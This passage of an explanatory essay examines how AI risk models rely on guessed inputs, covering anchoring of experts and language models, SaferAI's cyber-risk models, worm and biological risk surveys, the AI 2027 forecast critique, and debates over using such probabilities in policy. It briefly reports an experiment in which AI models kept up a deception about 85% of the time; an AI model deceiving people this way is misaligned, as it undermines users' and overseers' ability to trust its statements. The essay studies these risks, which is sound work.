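AI researchers also give different answers to similar questions. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median researcher put the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5%. The median was 10% among researchers who were asked about this happening because humans can't control AI, although that is only one way it could happen. The researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would beat humans at every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks,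 so the second date should be no later than the first.

These gaps show that even specialists' estimates aren't stable enough for a modeller to assume that a placeholder won't affect them. No printed number caused the gaps, though, and the first looks more like the unpacking effect than anchoring, since one version of the question named a cause.

### Language models as estimators

Modellers increasingly use language models to fill in or check their inputs, often by pasting in a table that already contains numbers. These numbers can anchor the language model too. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports that uninformative numbers shift both a model's answer and the probabilities it assigns to other possible answers.

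Models that reason step by step before answering seem to anchor less. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) compares several remedies and finds that reasoning helps most, though none removes the effect completely. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a similar result for price negotiations, but also a conflicting one from Lou and Sun, who found that stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when the prompt asked them to reason or to ignore the number. Lou and Sun tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

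In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that language models resist an anchor when they are confident and are susceptible when they are unsure, whether or not they are right. If this holds generally, language models will anchor most on the probabilities for which nobody has data, which are the ones risk modellers most want help with. Several language models given the same placeholder may then agree mainly because of it.

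An analyst can check for anchoring more easily with a language model than with a human expert, who can't forget a number they have seen. The analyst can ask the model for the bug rate in three separate sessions, one with no placeholder, one with 0.5% and one with 20%, and see how much the answers differ.

### From a shifted estimate to a different decision

No published experiment appears to have compared people who saw a labelled placeholder in a risk model with people who didn't. Research on anchoring suggests the placeholder would probably shift readers' estimates, but the size of the shift is unknown. It could be small if the label is clear and the readers know the subject.

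We also don't know whether the shift would persist after later evidence. The legal experiments come closest to testing this, because participants read about the case and saw a number. In studies that compared a number with none, the effect was 0.43 when the case description was longer than 1,000 words and 0.55 when it was shorter. In studies that compared high and low numbers, length made almost no difference. But participants usually got the number and the facts at the same time, while a company would get test results weeks or months after seeing the placeholder.

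A calculation shows when later evidence should be enough. Suppose one team starts with a bug rate of 5% and another, which saw a lower placeholder, with 1%. Each gives its starting estimate as much weight as 100 observed deployments. Then 20 of 1,000 test deployments turn out to have bugs:

- First team: (5 + 20) / 1,100 ≈ 2.3%
- Second team: (1 + 20) / 1,100 ≈ 1.9%

The teams' estimates started a factor of 5 apart and now nearly agree. Now suppose their starting estimates for malicious code are 0.1% and 0.01%, and they see no incidents in 1,000 deployments. Both estimates fall to an eleventh of their original value, so one is still ten times the other. Tests can correct a bad placeholder for a common failure, but for a rare one the starting number may influence the estimate for years. Real teams may do worse if the number also affects which evidence they notice.

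The evidence that anchors change decisions is stronger, since choosing a prison sentence is a decision. But a judge picks a number from a continuous scale, so any shift toward the anchor changes the sentence. A company deciding whether to use the research assistant has only two options, so anchoring changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold for using it.

The assistant's other risks cost $770 a month, so it stays within its $2,000 budget as long as the chance of buggy code is below 6.15%. With a pull of 0.36 towards the 5% placeholder, a team that would have estimated 6.5% says just under 6% and approves the assistant, while a team that would have estimated 8% says 6.9% and still rejects it. The placeholder changes the decision only for teams that would have estimated between 6.15% and about 6.8%. With the stronger pull of 0.62 from the Mississippi question,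 that range extends to about 8%.

A strict budget rule could make anchoring matter more. If scale distortion is the right theory, a low anchor may reduce the percentage a manager writes down, even though the manager still considers the assistant too risky and would refuse to use it. A company that compares the total with a budget instead of asking the manager could then approve the assistant because of that low percentage.

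### The number nobody wrote down

Defenders of placeholders can reply that leaving a cell blank doesn't prevent anchoring, because people then start from a number of their own. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the answer from that product.

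People's own best guesses can also anchor the ranges they put around them. Tversky and Kahneman reported that in most studies, the true value fell outside people's 98% ranges about 30% of the time. They blamed this partly on people starting from their best guess and not moving far enough in either direction. Bystranowski and colleagues suspect that participants in the legal experiments who saw no number supplied their own anchors. That would explain why judgments made after high and low numbers differed more from each other than from judgments made without a number.

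Removing the numbers would not make people neutral, because they would still have private anchors. Other people can at least see a printed number and argue with it. But private anchors differ, so the errors partly cancel when a team averages its estimates, and the spread shows how much its members disagree. A printed 5% draws everyone's estimates toward the same number, which makes the team appear to agree.

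A team can get most of the benefit of both the placeholder and independent estimates by asking its experts for their estimates before showing them the placeholder. It could also run the missing experiment on whether placeholders anchor experts, by giving half of its experts a model that contains 5% and the other half the same model with 1%. If the effect is as large as the average in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, about 25 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect is only 0.4 standard deviations, the team would need about 100 in each group.

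## How much of today's AI risk modelling rests on guessed inputs?

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has built some of the most detailed models of AI risk so far. Its researchers published three linked papers in December 2025. Touzet and colleagues compared how five other industries model risk, Murray and colleagues set out a method for modelling AI risk, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applied that method to nine kinds of cyberattack. These models are a big improvement on the Delegation Risk Framework's illustrative figures, because the team explains where its numbers came from. But most of the numbers for AI's effect are still guesses, and a language model made most of those guesses.

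### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The team combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept nine combinations that seemed realistic and likely to change with AI. They range from amateurs sending phishing emails to spies working for the most capable states. In one, a ransomware gang steals a small company's files, locks the originals and demands payment.

For each scenario, the expected yearly damage is

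attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

With invented values of 100 gangs, 50 attempts per gang a year, a 2% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, the total damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four values by half, the damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product of probabilities, one for each tactic the attack needs. The team took the tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving from one computer to another. An attack succeeds only if every tactic it needs succeeds, and each probability is the chance that a tactic works given that the previous one did.

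The researchers first estimated all these numbers for a world without useful AI. They drew on case studies and data from law enforcement and security companies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. This baseline is the best-supported part of the models, but it has gaps. Success rates are especially hard to find because attackers seldom publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. Even the total damage from cybercrime is uncertain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which compares 27 estimates, warns that this uncertainty makes it hard for AI developers to tell when a new model would breach a damage threshold. An expert reviewed each finished baseline, but the SaferAI team admits that seeing the numbers may have anchored the reviewer.

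To connect AI's abilities to these numbers, the team looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The best scores the team used, from 2025, were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Neither tests how well an AI system can deceive people, which phishing depends on.

A benchmark score doesn't show how many more companies will lose their files. The team therefore asked cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with help from an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. The nine answered alone, discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered again. This took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for the small-company ransomware scenario alone.

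For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, answer in the role of five different experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible ones.

Finally, the team modelled each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, with a probability distribution for each quantity. Once someone sets the benchmark scores at the top of the network, a Monte Carlo simulation produces a distribution for the yearly damage.

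In each round, the computer takes all its values from a single expert. This keeps a pessimist's answers together and avoids the mixing that lowered Bates's estimate of AI risk.

| Input | Where it came from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and damage without AI | Incident data, case studies, expert review | Partly measured |
| AI's benchmark scores | Published tests | Measured |
| AI's effect on small-company ransomware | Nine human experts | Elicited |
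| AI's effect on the other eight scenarios | One language model in five roles | Elicited |
| Attackers' access to AI's dangerous abilities | Assumed to be complete | Placeholder |
| Defenders' response to AI | Assumed not to change | Placeholder |

The team justifies both placeholders by arguing that determined attackers can still get round the safeguards on most models, and that criminals probably adopt new tools faster than their victims do. But both assumptions raise the estimated damage, and the first makes the risk models less useful to an AI company. To judge whether its safeguards are good enough to release a model, a company needs the probability that attackers get past them, which the team left out of the calculation.

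### What the cyber models found

The AI systems of 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage from phishing rose most, because AI can research targets and write them personalised emails. AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks raised the damage further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell. The language model's output attributed this to existing AI tools, which could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That is possible, but the team also traced the fall to the language model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This difference alone lowers the mean.

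Suppose, for example, that the baseline damage has a median of $1 million and is uncertain by a factor of 10 either way. With a lognormal distribution, its mean is about $2.7 million. If an estimator keeps the median at $1 million for attacks that use AI but is uncertain only by a factor of 3, the mean falls to about $1.25 million. The expected damage falls by more than half, even though the estimator doesn't think AI makes a typical attack less harmful.

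In the ransomware scenario with human experts, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The risk models multiply three such quantities, so if each estimate were 70% lower, the product would be about 37 times lower (0.3³ = 0.027). In the finished risk model, the humans' estimated increase in damage was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

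The language model was also inconsistent. It sometimes estimated less damage from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though the prompt explained that the system could solve all the easier ones too. Human experts made similar mistakes less often. One expert gave an AI-assisted value that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had ignored it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

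Nobody has compared the estimates with later attacks, so neither group has been shown to be right. In an earlier comparison, a language model's estimates differed from a human panel's by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. A language model can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but this doesn't make it accurate. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add that using language models this way is circular, since they estimate the risks of systems like themselves.

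The human experts' results were also very uncertain. Their mean estimate of the damage was above the middle half of the distribution because a small share of very high values raised it. The spread grew as the imagined AI became more capable. All four factors contributed about equally to the spread, so measuring any one of them would not narrow the result much.

Jackson and colleagues criticise most current AI risk models for assuming that their parameters are independent. A model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten, like the ransomware model, has 45. The SaferAI team partly addresses this by making each tactic conditional on the previous one and by sampling one expert at a time. Their formula still doesn't allow for criminals launching more attacks when attacks become more profitable, or for companies spending more on defence when their losses rise.

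Asking experts directly about total damage might capture such reactions, since experts can consider them even if no formula includes them. But experts may imagine different attacks. The team would like to compare the two methods but has not yet done so.

Jackson and colleagues also report a view from the workshop that many such models give a lower bound on risk because they cover only some scenarios. This is true only if the risks of the covered scenarios aren't overestimated. Nine estimates that are each three times too high could add up to more than the true total.

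The SaferAI team recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions and suggests using the models to compare risks and set priorities instead. That advice is sensible for comparisons within one scenario, but comparisons between scenarios are less reliable. The language model's narrow ranges lowered the mean most in the scenarios with the most skewed baselines, so the errors don't cancel when someone ranks espionage against phishing.

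Better inputs would have to come from experiments in which people attempt attacks with and without AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Such studies are expensive, can't realistically include a hostile state's best hackers, and only measure AI systems that already exist. Their results could still replace some of the guesses about less skilled attackers.

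### Computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) models a single threat to help AI companies decide which abilities to test for and when to add safeguards. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from two 2017 worms that destroyed or locked data, WannaCry and NotPetya, at about $1 billion and $10 billion. Both worms used an attack method developed by the US National Security Agency and then leaked. Halstead and Righetti argue that developing such "elite exploits" is much harder than the rest of the work of building a worm, so AI that made it easy would remove the main obstacle.

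Halstead and Righetti's model multiplies three things: how many attackers could build such a worm, how willing they would be to release it, and how much damage it would do. Past worms give some evidence about all three. For the rest, Halstead and Righetti relied on their own judgement and a survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round.

The survey compared a world in which AI stops improving with one in which AI lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits within three months. The 25% is part of the scenario respondents had to imagine, not a forecast, so it doesn't need evidence in the way an estimate does.

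In that situation, the model's expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1–10 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents for the overall risk directly, and their answers implied a risk about three to five times as high as without the AI advance. These direct answers are a useful check because they don't depend on the model's three factors. But the respondents had already read an earlier version of the report, which may have anchored them, so their broad agreement with it is weaker evidence than if they had answered before reading it.

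Respondents agreed more on the total than on its parts. They disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Carlsmith's reviewers had shown the same pattern.

They also estimated the effect of two safeguards. One was to keep the AI model on the company's own servers, with measures to make it refuse dangerous requests. The other was to give selected defenders the model four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought each would reduce the risk, but respondents differed widely on how much. Some doubted that four months would be enough to fix the flaws defenders found.

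The forecasts of when AI would reach this level soon became outdated. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029, but Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at building exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti don't think the condition has been met, because nobody has released such a model without strong safeguards, but they can't rule out that one released that way would meet it. The damage estimates assume the ability exists, so a company can still use them if it discards the dates.

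### Biological attacks

Estimates of biological risk are based on less evidence than estimates of cyber risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident records, while biosecurity experts mostly have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Biological risk estimates therefore come mainly from expert elicitation.

Righetti used the same conditional approach, according to Murray and colleagues. He estimated how much the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. An experiment could measure whether AI has that effect on students, but estimating how much it would raise the probability of an epidemic would still require judgement.

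In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% if companies put strong safeguards on their models and suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Most experts had not expected a model to match the virologists on that test before 2030, but one already had by the time the institute published its results. Their error on a forecast that a test could check within months is a reason to distrust their 1.5% estimate as well, though judging how fast AI improves and judging what terrorists would do with it are different skills.

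Fifty years without such an epidemic would only rule out yearly probabilities above about 6%, so the historical record can't confirm or refute the experts' three figures, which are all far lower. The comparison between 1.5% and 0.4% is probably more useful than either figure, since an expert who overestimates the number of willing terrorists will overestimate both. It shows that the experts expected these safeguards to remove most of the added risk.

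### Adapting nuclear methods and setting thresholds

Wisakanto and colleagues have tried to adapt nuclear risk assessment to AI without the data that nuclear engineers have. In their method, assessors work through a list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then place each harm in broad bands of severity and likelihood instead of giving it an exact probability. A likelihood band can span a factor of ten or more.

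Such bands convey uncertainty more honestly than a figure like 0.0013, but they don't add evidence. An assessor who can't tell whether an event's probability is one in 100 or one in 100,000 still has to choose a band. An error near the edge of a band can also change which precautions a company takes.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a threshold. Researchers would start with expert estimates and update them as observations come in. But the number of inputs can grow quickly. An event with 5 yes-or-no causes may need 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and an event with 10 may need 1,024. Few experts could answer that many questions carefully, so a modeller who wants a realistic network may fill much of it with placeholders.

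Most AI companies don't use probabilities. Their safety frameworks mainly set capability thresholds, such as whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, and specify what the company will do if a model crosses them. Jackson and colleagues object that such phrases are too vague to enforce consistently. A capability test also can't show how much harm would follow or whether the safeguards reduce it enough.

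California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, which it describes in terms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. These figures specify how large the harm must be but not how likely, so they are not a complete risk threshold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define those methods.

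Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing an aircraft from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. An AI regulator could write a similar rule, but nobody could currently show that a model complied with it.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, want numbers only where the evidence supports them. They consider cybersecurity the best candidate because it has a long record of incidents, and because AI will probably break into poorly defended systems before well-defended ones. Early, smaller attacks would then supply data for estimating later ones. For some other risks, they judge the error bars unacceptably large and recommend sorting AI systems by which steps of a harmful scenario have already occurred. They find the severity of losing control of an AI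 system particularly hard to estimate. This seems right, though it means the largest possible harms get the least precise thresholds.

Some companies also use safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers have proposed giving each claim in the argument a probability and combining them. Murray and colleagues warn that the overall claim then needs extremely strong support for every part. If a case depends on 20 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 82%. To reach 99% overall, each claim would need a probability of about 99.95%.

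Independence is a fairly cautious assumption here, since without it the chance that all 20 claims are true could be anywhere between 80% and 99%. But a company that can't tell 99% from 99.95% for a claim about an AI system's motives can use the calculation only to find the weakest claims, not to show that the system is safe.

### A forecast that depended on its curve

Some AI forecasts get most of their result from an assumption about the model's structure, even though some of their inputs are well measured. The best-known example is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. One version of the model started from the length of the tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, and projected how soon AI would outperform the best human programmers.

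The blogger titotal published a long critique that June. Its central complaint was that the result came from an assumed growth curve more than from the data. In the curve at issue, each doubling of the task length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for n doublings is

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This can never exceed 45 months, so AI can complete tasks of unlimited length in less than four years, wherever it starts.

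| Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| Unlimited | Never | 45 months |

A starting point about a thousand times worse adds ten doublings to the forecast. These take 45 months if the doubling time is constant, but only about 10 months on the accelerating curve. A modeller using the accelerating curve could therefore get the starting measurement badly wrong and hardly notice. Sampling the inputs from wide distributions wouldn't reveal the problem either if every sample used the same curve.

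Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and said they would fix most of them. They still thought their main conclusion held, that AI could plausibly outperform the best programmers by 2027. The case for some acceleration is reasonable. A person who can manage a two-year project can usually manage a four-year one, so an AI system that has learned to plan long tasks may not need many new skills for longer ones. This supports a curve that speeds up at some point, but it doesn't establish the 10% figure.

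AI has since improved quickly, which counts against anyone who took titotal's critique as a reason to expect slow progress. This improvement doesn't show that the curve was right, because a constant but shorter doubling time could also produce several years of fast progress.

Judgement still plays a large part in the group's forecasts. The AI Futures Project, as the group is now called, considers the trend in task length the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate programming. But a forecaster also has to judge what length of task AI must be able to complete, with 80% reliability, before it can take over the work. Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of that length from three years to one because a new Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, impressed him. If task length kept doubling every 4.5 months, that change alone would bring the forecast forward by about seven months.

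### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of postponement

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), or about 5–7% of the six-week delay.

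A related calculation helps explain why the effect could be so small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. They estimated the effect of a proposal that companies wait 60 days before using each new AI system for their own research. In the model, this postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, postponed it by 37 days. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous system, which is only slightly worse. A single delay to one company's training run should matter much less than a wait that applies to every new system.

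Models of this kind need an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research and how fast that effect is growing. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's employees reported that AI's speed-up of their coding had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Their reports, adjusted for an unusually strong model, suggested that the added speed was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because researchers he respected felt that growth was slower. Forecasters in the group expected programming to be fully automated at a speed-up of about 20 times, although their full model gave 32.

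These choices greatly affect the dates. If the speed-up is now 4 times and has to reach 20 times, it will take about 9 months with a doubling time of 3.5 months and about 13 months with a doubling time of 5 months. The four-month difference is about 50 times as long as the postponement the group estimated.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days is still meaningful because it compares a future with the delay to one without it. A mistake about the doubling time affects both futures, so much of it cancels out. But a mistake about how much research depends on having the newest model doesn't cancel out, so the postponement will be longer if Anthropic's researchers need that model far more than the forecasters think.

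Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 20 to 30 days, so neither figure supports the hope that it would gain the world a year. But Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training, which the estimate doesn't measure. Six weeks of useful safety work could justify the delay even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

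### Have any of these models changed a decision?

None of these models is publicly known to have changed a decision. The SaferAI team has begun helping AI safety institutes and the European Commission develop their own risk models, which could eventually affect regulation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that US Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, but not that he did anything differently as a result. *AI 2027* is also a story about the future, and it may have impressed him for reasons unrelated to the model behind it.

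The estimate of the training delay's effect came too late to influence the decision to delay, but it could still influence whether the delay is extended. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei said he might extend it if he is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That condition depends on his judgement of the company's work, not on a calculated level of risk.

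## Should governments act on such probabilities?

Politicians who have never examined a risk model still hear such numbers, for example that AI experts see a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on them. They worry that a government will restrict people's freedom because of such a forecast, for instance by stopping developers from releasing AI models openly. They don't object to researchers making these forecasts, and they think companies may find them useful.

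Narayanan and Kapoor write that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that imposes a burdensome rule because of a probability therefore has to explain where the probability came from. The forecaster could point to similar past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of accurate forecasts. They argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have none of these, so their probabilities are guesses.

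### No similar cases and no theory

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such class for human extinction from AI. People have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely humans are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

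One reply, reported by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), is that every event is unique in some way, so whether it has a reference class depends on how one describes it. No country had ever left the euro when Greece seemed likely to in 2015, but forecasters could still compare its case with other failed negotiations or with countries leaving treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but rightly point out that extinction from AI is much further from any past event than a Greek exit would have been.

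A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can use thousands of recorded small impacts to work out how often large ones should happen. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how societies and AI systems will behave.

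Researchers can now measure some of the steps that might lead to an AI catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites an experiment in which AI models kept up a deception about 85% of the time. But the experiment doesn't show when a model would start deceiving people outside the laboratory, or how society would respond, so Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about the overall probability of catastrophe.

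Disagreement among forecasters also supports those who doubt that governments should act on such probabilities. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the middle half of the AI experts gave probabilities of extinction from AI between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. These differences remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

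### Can anyone score forecasts of rare events?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks can be trusted. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. A second also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%, and so badly overstates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, or a trillion under another common scoring rule.

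These figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only 1% of the questions are about events with a probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, luck would mostly cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question was about an event with a probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Larger errors could be detected with fewer questions. For example, if somebody gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the estimates are probably too high, since there was only a 5% chance of that result if they were right.

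So we can find out whether somebody exaggerates small risks. But nobody has hundreds of past questions that resemble an AI catastrophe, and a person who is good at judging the chance of a coup may not be good at judging the chance of such a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about track records still holds, but the reason is the lack of a reference class rather than the arithmetic.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published probabilities are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also give an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think unsure forecasters will choose the high end of their range. This second argument is weak. As they say in a footnote, the best strategy under such a rule is to report the mean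 of the range. The mean is often higher than the forecaster's middle estimate, but it is also the right number for calculating expected harm.

### Refusing to give a number

Officials who make a decision without stating a probability still make an assumption about it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion a year and halve the chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. An official who rejects the rule as too expensive is treating the chance as lower than that, even if they say that nobody can know it. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) make this point about foreign policy in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, arguing that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough to justify the costs.

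The official only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 0.2%, so the hidden number doesn't have to be precise. They could also reject the rule because they doubt it would halve the risk, but then they could state that doubt and somebody could check it.

Replacing the number with words can also cause misunderstandings. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

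Another reply is that the uncertainty also applies to arguments against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of catastrophe. A reader objected under their essay that it is hard to be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They promise to defend the claim in a later essay, but it too is a judgement about an event with no reference class.

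The duty to justify rules also applies to a decision not to make them. A developer can reasonably object to a ban that rests on a guess, and a person who would be harmed in a catastrophe can just as reasonably object to being exposed to it because somebody else guessed that it wouldn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a respectable political principle, but it needs its own defence, because it doesn't follow from the probabilities being unreliable.

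### How much accuracy do words lose?

When forecasters give numbers, such as "10% by the end of June", researchers can check how well calibrated they are and whether their precise judgements contain any information. A phrase like "a real possibility" is hard to check this way because almost any outcome fits it. Friedman and colleagues tested whether precise judgements were informative using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions included who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

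They scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Then they rounded the forecasts to imitate vaguer language. With three categories (low, moderate and high confidence), every forecast above 67% became 83%. The table gives the average increase in error.

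| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The seven official terms are recommended to US intelligence analysts and include "even chance" for 45–55%. Rounding forecasts to these terms did little harm to accuracy, except for superforecasters. The study is good evidence against the vaguest language, such as "we judge that", but it doesn't show that most people need percentages. Even the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability.

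The largest figures in the table look more dramatic than they are because superforecasters' errors were already small. If someone gives a 2% probability to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two categories, raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as high but still quite good.

Officials who have to use such probabilities are often badly calibrated themselves. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated how likely statements were to be true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The officials were answering a quick survey, so they would probably do better on a real decision. Those who answered in words such as "almost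 certain" were just as overconfident, so avoiding numbers doesn't cure overconfidence, but two minutes of training reduced it significantly.

### Why this may not apply to AI catastrophe

On average, the tournament's forecasters made their predictions 76 days before a question closed. They also answered many questions and could learn from the results. A person who estimates the chance of human extinction by 2100 gets no such feedback.

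The benefits of precision were also less clear for small probabilities. Friedman and colleagues divided forecasts into seven equal categories, the lowest running from 0 to 14%. Rounding forecasts in that category to its midpoint made them 3.4% worse on average, but the median result improved slightly. Under a different scoring rule, rounding improved both the average and the median. Superforecasters lost a lot of accuracy when their small probabilities were rounded, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes Friedman as saying that precision helped especially with very rare events. But for the second scoring rule the team had to treat every 0% forecast as 1%, so that test can't show whether anyone can tell a risk of one in 100 from one in a million.

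The tournament therefore supports putting numbers on short-range questions about AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. People can at least tell when such forecasts are wrong. The experts who thought no AI model would match a team of virologists before 2030 were wrong within months, and nobody could have shown this if the experts had only said "not soon".

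### Belief and plausibility

Lohn looks for a position between giving a single probability and giving no number. He attributes part of the disagreement about AI to people using one number to express both how likely a catastrophe is and how little they know.

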